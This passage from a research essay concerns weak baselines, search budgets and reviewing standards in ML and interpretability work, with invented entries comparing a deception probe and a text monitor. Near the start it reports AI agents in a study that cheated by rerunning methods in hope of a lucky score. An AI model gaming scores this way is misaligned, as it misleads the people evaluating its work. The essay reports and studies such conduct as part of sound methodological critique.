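The scoring rule makes feedback especially valuable. An idea scored zero if it failed to improve any one of the three to five benchmarks, or if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. An agent could see the zero and adjust its method, but a person's idea stayed at zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the abilities check with a score above zero. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to outscore the best human idea, which is at least 20 scored attempts if they worked at an even pace.

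A fairer test would give people several rounds of scores, or compare their four or so ideas with four first attempts by agents. A second experiment in the same study was better matched. Agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others, with the same tools and budget. The two groups of runs did about equally well.

The agents also exploited repeated tries on their own. In 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, they reran the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

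### A table for reporting the search

Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. About three quarters reported the best settings found, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. Without those details, readers can't tell how much of a method's lead over its baselines comes from the search. The table below adapts their checklist to a comparison between methods, with invented entries for a deception probe and a language-model monitor.

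| Item | Probe | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Settings and ranges | Layers 10 to 30; regularization 0.001 to 100 | 40 prompts written in advance |
| Search | 40 random trials | All 40 prompts |
| Labelled examples | 500 for training | The same 500, with 20 in each prompt |
| Choice of setting | AUROC on 200 validation answers | The same |
| Access | Activations | Text |
| Computation for the search | 2 GPU hours | 30 GPU hours |
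| Human effort, including earlier development | 60 hours | 10 hours |
| Expected best AUROC after 1, 5 and 20 trials | 0.80, 0.87, 0.90 | 0.85, 0.88, 0.89 |
| Test AUROC, with range over five runs | 0.89 (0.88 to 0.90) | 0.88 (0.87 to 0.89) |

Here the monitor is the better choice if someone can try only a few settings, and the probe does slightly better only after a longer search. The unbiased formula works for the prompts because it gives the average best score among n prompts picked at random from the 40. It would not work if the researchers had rewritten each prompt after seeing the previous one's score.

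### When equal budgets are unfair

Giving every method the same number of trials favors methods with few settings. Ten trials are plenty for a method with one setting, but a grid with five values for each of six settings has 15,625 combinations. Lucic and colleagues consider this advantage fair, because people who use the methods face the same search. This is a good argument if the claim is that a method is useful in practice. If the claim is about the best score a method can reach, researchers should continue each search until more trials barely improve the best score, even if one method needs many more trials than another.

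Giving each method the same number of trials also doesn't account for earlier work on it. Years of experience have narrowed the sensible ranges for a popular baseline, and the inventors of a new method have usually tuned it throughout its development. Dodge and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully correct for this, but they point out that some unequal comparisons are still conclusive. If a method wins with the smaller budget, tuning it more would not reverse the result. Researchers who can't match the budgets should therefore give more tuning to the baseline when they claim that a new method is better, and to the method they are criticizing when they claim that it adds nothing, as in the tests of SAE probes.

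## What makes researchers use strong baselines

Authors have little reason to give a baseline extra tuning, because it usually makes their own result look smaller. Researchers in three fields outside AI safety have checked how strong the baselines in published papers are.

### How common weak baselines are

Text search has the longest record. In an evaluation programme called TREC, research groups run their search engines on the same documents and queries, so later researchers can compare their baselines with the original entries. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) examined a decade of papers and found that the baselines were generally weak, often scoring below the median original entry. A shorter account of the survey, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, covers 108 papers. On one collection, a free search engine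 beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

Many later papers cited the survey as proof that text search had stopped improving. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, consider this a misreading. The survey's graphs compared later results for short queries with the best original entries, which mostly used longer descriptions of what the user wanted. Some later results were better than the best original entries for short queries, and on two collections most were.

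Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, looked at 109 papers from 2005 to 2018 that used a single TREC collection. In 36 of them (33%), the baseline scored below the median original entry. In 65 (60%), even the best result was below what a standard method achieves with its default settings. They concluded that the field had not heeded the 2009 warning. The overall percentages cannot show this, because some of the papers predate it. But the 18 papers that used neural methods almost certainly came later, and eight of them (44%) had a baseline below the median.

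In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce 18 papers on neural networks that recommend items such as films, and succeeded with only seven. Simple methods, tuned with 35 trials each, often beat six of those seven. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural network. In an extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could beat 11 of the 12 networks they could reproduce.

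Weak baselines are also common in research on using neural networks to solve fluid-flow equations faster than conventional solvers. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 papers that claimed to beat a conventional solver, and judged that 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some papers compared a rough answer from the network with a far more accurate one from the solver, which would have been faster if run at lower accuracy. Others chose an inefficient solver. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, and the solver won seven. In another, the network's speed advantage shrank from 1,000 times to seven times. They mostly chose highly cited papers for these tests, so the seven losses are not an estimate for the whole field.

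These rates are not comparable, because each study defined a weak baseline differently. In interpretability, the pilot study by Joshi and colleagues counted claims that are stronger than the method supports. This is a related fault, but a paper with a strong baseline can also overstate its claim.

### Gains that disappear against stronger systems

A gain over a weak baseline is still useful if it carries over to stronger systems. Kharazmi and colleagues tested this with 71 search engines from TREC and nine versions of techniques that make search results more varied. One version significantly improved four of the 19 weakest engines but none of the ten strongest, and made eight of the strongest significantly worse. Another version, which had the official list of each query's possible meanings, improved 18 of the weakest engines but only one of the strongest. The strong engines still had room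 to improve, since the best possible ordering of the same documents scored 24% higher on average than the techniques.

Yang and colleagues added five neural networks to a well-tuned conventional search method, and only one produced a significant improvement. A new technique may help a weak system by supplying something that a strong one already has. A deception probe that helps a weak text monitor might therefore add nothing to a strong one.

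### Why authors and reviewers accept them

Weak baselines can become common even if nobody cheats. Suppose 100 teams each invent a method. Ten of the methods would beat a strong baseline, and another 40 would beat only a weak one. If every team uses the weak baseline and publishes any win, 50 papers appear, and 80% of them describe methods that would not beat a strong baseline. A team that builds the strong baseline instead does more work and lowers its chance of a publishable win from 50% to 10%.

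Reviewers could push researchers to use stronger baselines, but Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, argue that reviewers value technical novelty highly, so authors have a reason to present a complicated new design even when most of the gain came from careful tuning. The field had also grown so quickly that experienced reviewers were scarce. A reviewer who spots a flaw may still recommend a paper with impressive numbers, because if it were rejected, the authors could submit it elsewhere without fixing anything. Lipton and Steinhardt present these causes as speculation based on their own experience.

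Lack of expertise can also lead researchers to use weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim point out that even specialists find it hard to predict which conventional solver will be fastest on a given equation, and many machine-learning researchers are not specialists. A weak baseline can then spread from paper to paper. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that several papers used the same neural recommender as a leading baseline, although simple methods beat it on one of the two datasets they discuss.

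Authors may also leave out comparisons that they expect to lose. McGreivy and Hakim compared their 76 papers with a random sample of 60 on physics-informed neural networks, a type of solver that is much slower than conventional ones. In the first group, 80% of abstracts mentioned relative speed or computing requirements, against 8% in the second. This contrast is exaggerated because a paper could enter the first group only if it compared speeds. Of the seven papers in the second group that compared speeds, five (71%) did so in the abstract. The other 53 never compared speeds, which is better evidence that authors leave out such comparisons.

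### Should interpretability have to beat baselines?

Some interpretability researchers want to judge methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues repeatedly saw promising results for SAEs disappear when they built a better baseline. They think progress on applications is the main way to learn whether a technique works, and that further work on SAEs in their current form should be justified by more successful applications. Their best argument is that other ways of judging methods have proved unreliable. SAEs have become better at reconstructing activations without becoming clearly better at detecting concepts, and they can produce readable latents from a network with random weights.

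The opposing view is that young sciences need time before they can compete with established engineering. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that many great advances took years to become useful. Marks raised a more specific objection to the probing experiments, which is that even a perfect SAE might lose to a linear probe. That SAE would still be extremely valuable to anyone trying to work out how the model computes its answers. If a perfect version of a method could fail a test, failing it is only weak evidence that the method lacks promise.

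This objection applies more to the choice of task than to practical tests in general. If the perfect SAE would help people understand a computation, researchers can choose a question that depends on that understanding and compare the SAE with other ways of answering it. Marks has also argued that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and incomplete interpretability should be useful already. That is plausible for finding the cause of a strange answer, but less so for proving that a model has no hidden goal, because an incomplete list of the model's concepts could leave that goal out.

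When a simple baseline catches up with an interpretability method, Marks concludes that the task was easier than it seemed, which weakens the earlier evidence for the method, and that tasks on which interpretability has an advantage are rarer than people thought. He expects an advantage where researchers cannot collect examples that separate the behaviour they want from a close substitute. For example, a model might report what it believes or what it thinks its user believes, and the two may agree on every question that people can check. A fair test should include the obvious alternative of putting the same effort into creating better examples.

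The baselines may also become weaker over time. Reading a model's outputs often explains its behaviour well enough today, but it could become less informative if future models reveal less in what they write. That is a good reason to develop white-box methods early, but to support a claim that a method will be needed later, researchers still have to build test cases in which reading the outputs fails.

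A new method can reasonably perform worse than an established one if the researchers claim only to have learned something about a model. They still need control conditions, such as a random network.

### What researchers have tried

**Public records of results.** Armstrong and colleagues built evaluatIR.org, a database where authors and reviewers could compare a new search result with earlier ones. They warned that few new methods could compete with established systems, so reviewers might reject honest papers outright. The high rate of weak baselines in later neural papers suggests that the database did not solve the problem. Public records can still influence a field. Kharazmi and colleagues describe how an annual evaluation of music search showed that scores on some tasks had stopped rising, after which researchers moved on to new problems.

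**Benchmarks with built-in baselines.** AxBench set a prompting score for later steering methods to beat, and authors testing those methods could not weaken it. But a fixed score does not improve when someone finds a better prompt. Authors may also copy the score when their own test differs, as Jørgensen and Hansen did with the scores for LoRA. Contests have a similar advantage because the organizers choose the task and the measure. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that funding agencies pay experts in each scientific field to set problems that conventional methods cannot solve or can solve only with great effort.

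**Reproducibility as a criterion for acceptance.** Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that researchers were sharing code for their main method more often, and thought this was probably because conferences had begun to consider reproducibility. Many still left out the code for tuning and for the baselines. A rule that only requires researchers to release their own method does little to expose a weak baseline. Reporting the full search for every method, as in the table for the deception probe and its monitor, would do more.

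In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan for an experiment before it is run, and the journal or conference promises to publish the results if the authors follow the plan. McGreivy and Hakim want machine-learning venues to offer this, because authors could then publish a loss to a strong baseline as easily as a win. Authors can get part of this benefit on their own by fixing a test in advance, as Luo and colleagues did for their steering test. They kept its unfavourable result despite good reasons to doubt one of the controls. Registered reports suit exploratory research less well, because researchers often don't know beforehand what they will measure.

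**Reusable comparisons.** Kharazmi and colleagues could test techniques on 71 search engines because TREC had kept every entry's results. A public collection of SAEs trained on random networks would similarly help interpretability researchers. Training enough of them for a significance test takes a lot of computation for a single paper, but little for a whole field that shares them.

Stricter standards could also slow research and keep unusual ideas from being published, a concern Lipton and Steinhardt discuss. Their example is a breakthrough paper on image recognition that combined several techniques without testing them separately. Some turned out to be unnecessary, but the experiments took so much computation that waiting for the tests might not have been worthwhile. They reply that better experiments often take only a few extra days, and that authors should publish an idea anyway if it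 cannot meet the standard. Their reply supports asking first for the comparisons that take the least work.

### Eight questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can usually answer the first three from the main text, while the others may require the appendix or the code.

1. Does any comparison test the claim that the paper makes? One method for describing a model's activations in words seemed to reveal the model's knowledge, until Li and colleagues reached the same average accuracy on Llama from the input text alone.
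2. What would a user try first? A comparison among steering methods only would have hidden that prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE latents in AxBench.
3. What does the method score when there is nothing to find? Heap and colleagues showed that SAEs on random networks can get interpretability scores close to those on trained ones.
4. Did the authors run the baseline themselves? In metric learning, many papers copied low scores that came from a poor implementation of the older methods.
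5. How many settings did the authors try for each method? The LSTM went from last place to first when Melis and colleagues tuned it as thoroughly as its newer rivals.
6. Are the methods equal in whatever they could sacrifice for a better score? This question would have caught the fluid solvers that were faster because they were less accurate, and the unlearning methods that forgot more because they damaged the whole model.
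7. Does the result hold on a fresh split of the data? One recommender beat the best simple method by 50% on its authors' own split of a film dataset. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data at random, it did no better than recommending the most popular films to everyone.
8. Would a worse paper have impressed me more? Lipton and Steinhardt suggest a question like this to stop reviewers from punishing careful work. Among the papers on fluid equations, those with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains, so a reviewer who favoured the largest gain would often have chosen a paper with a weak baseline.
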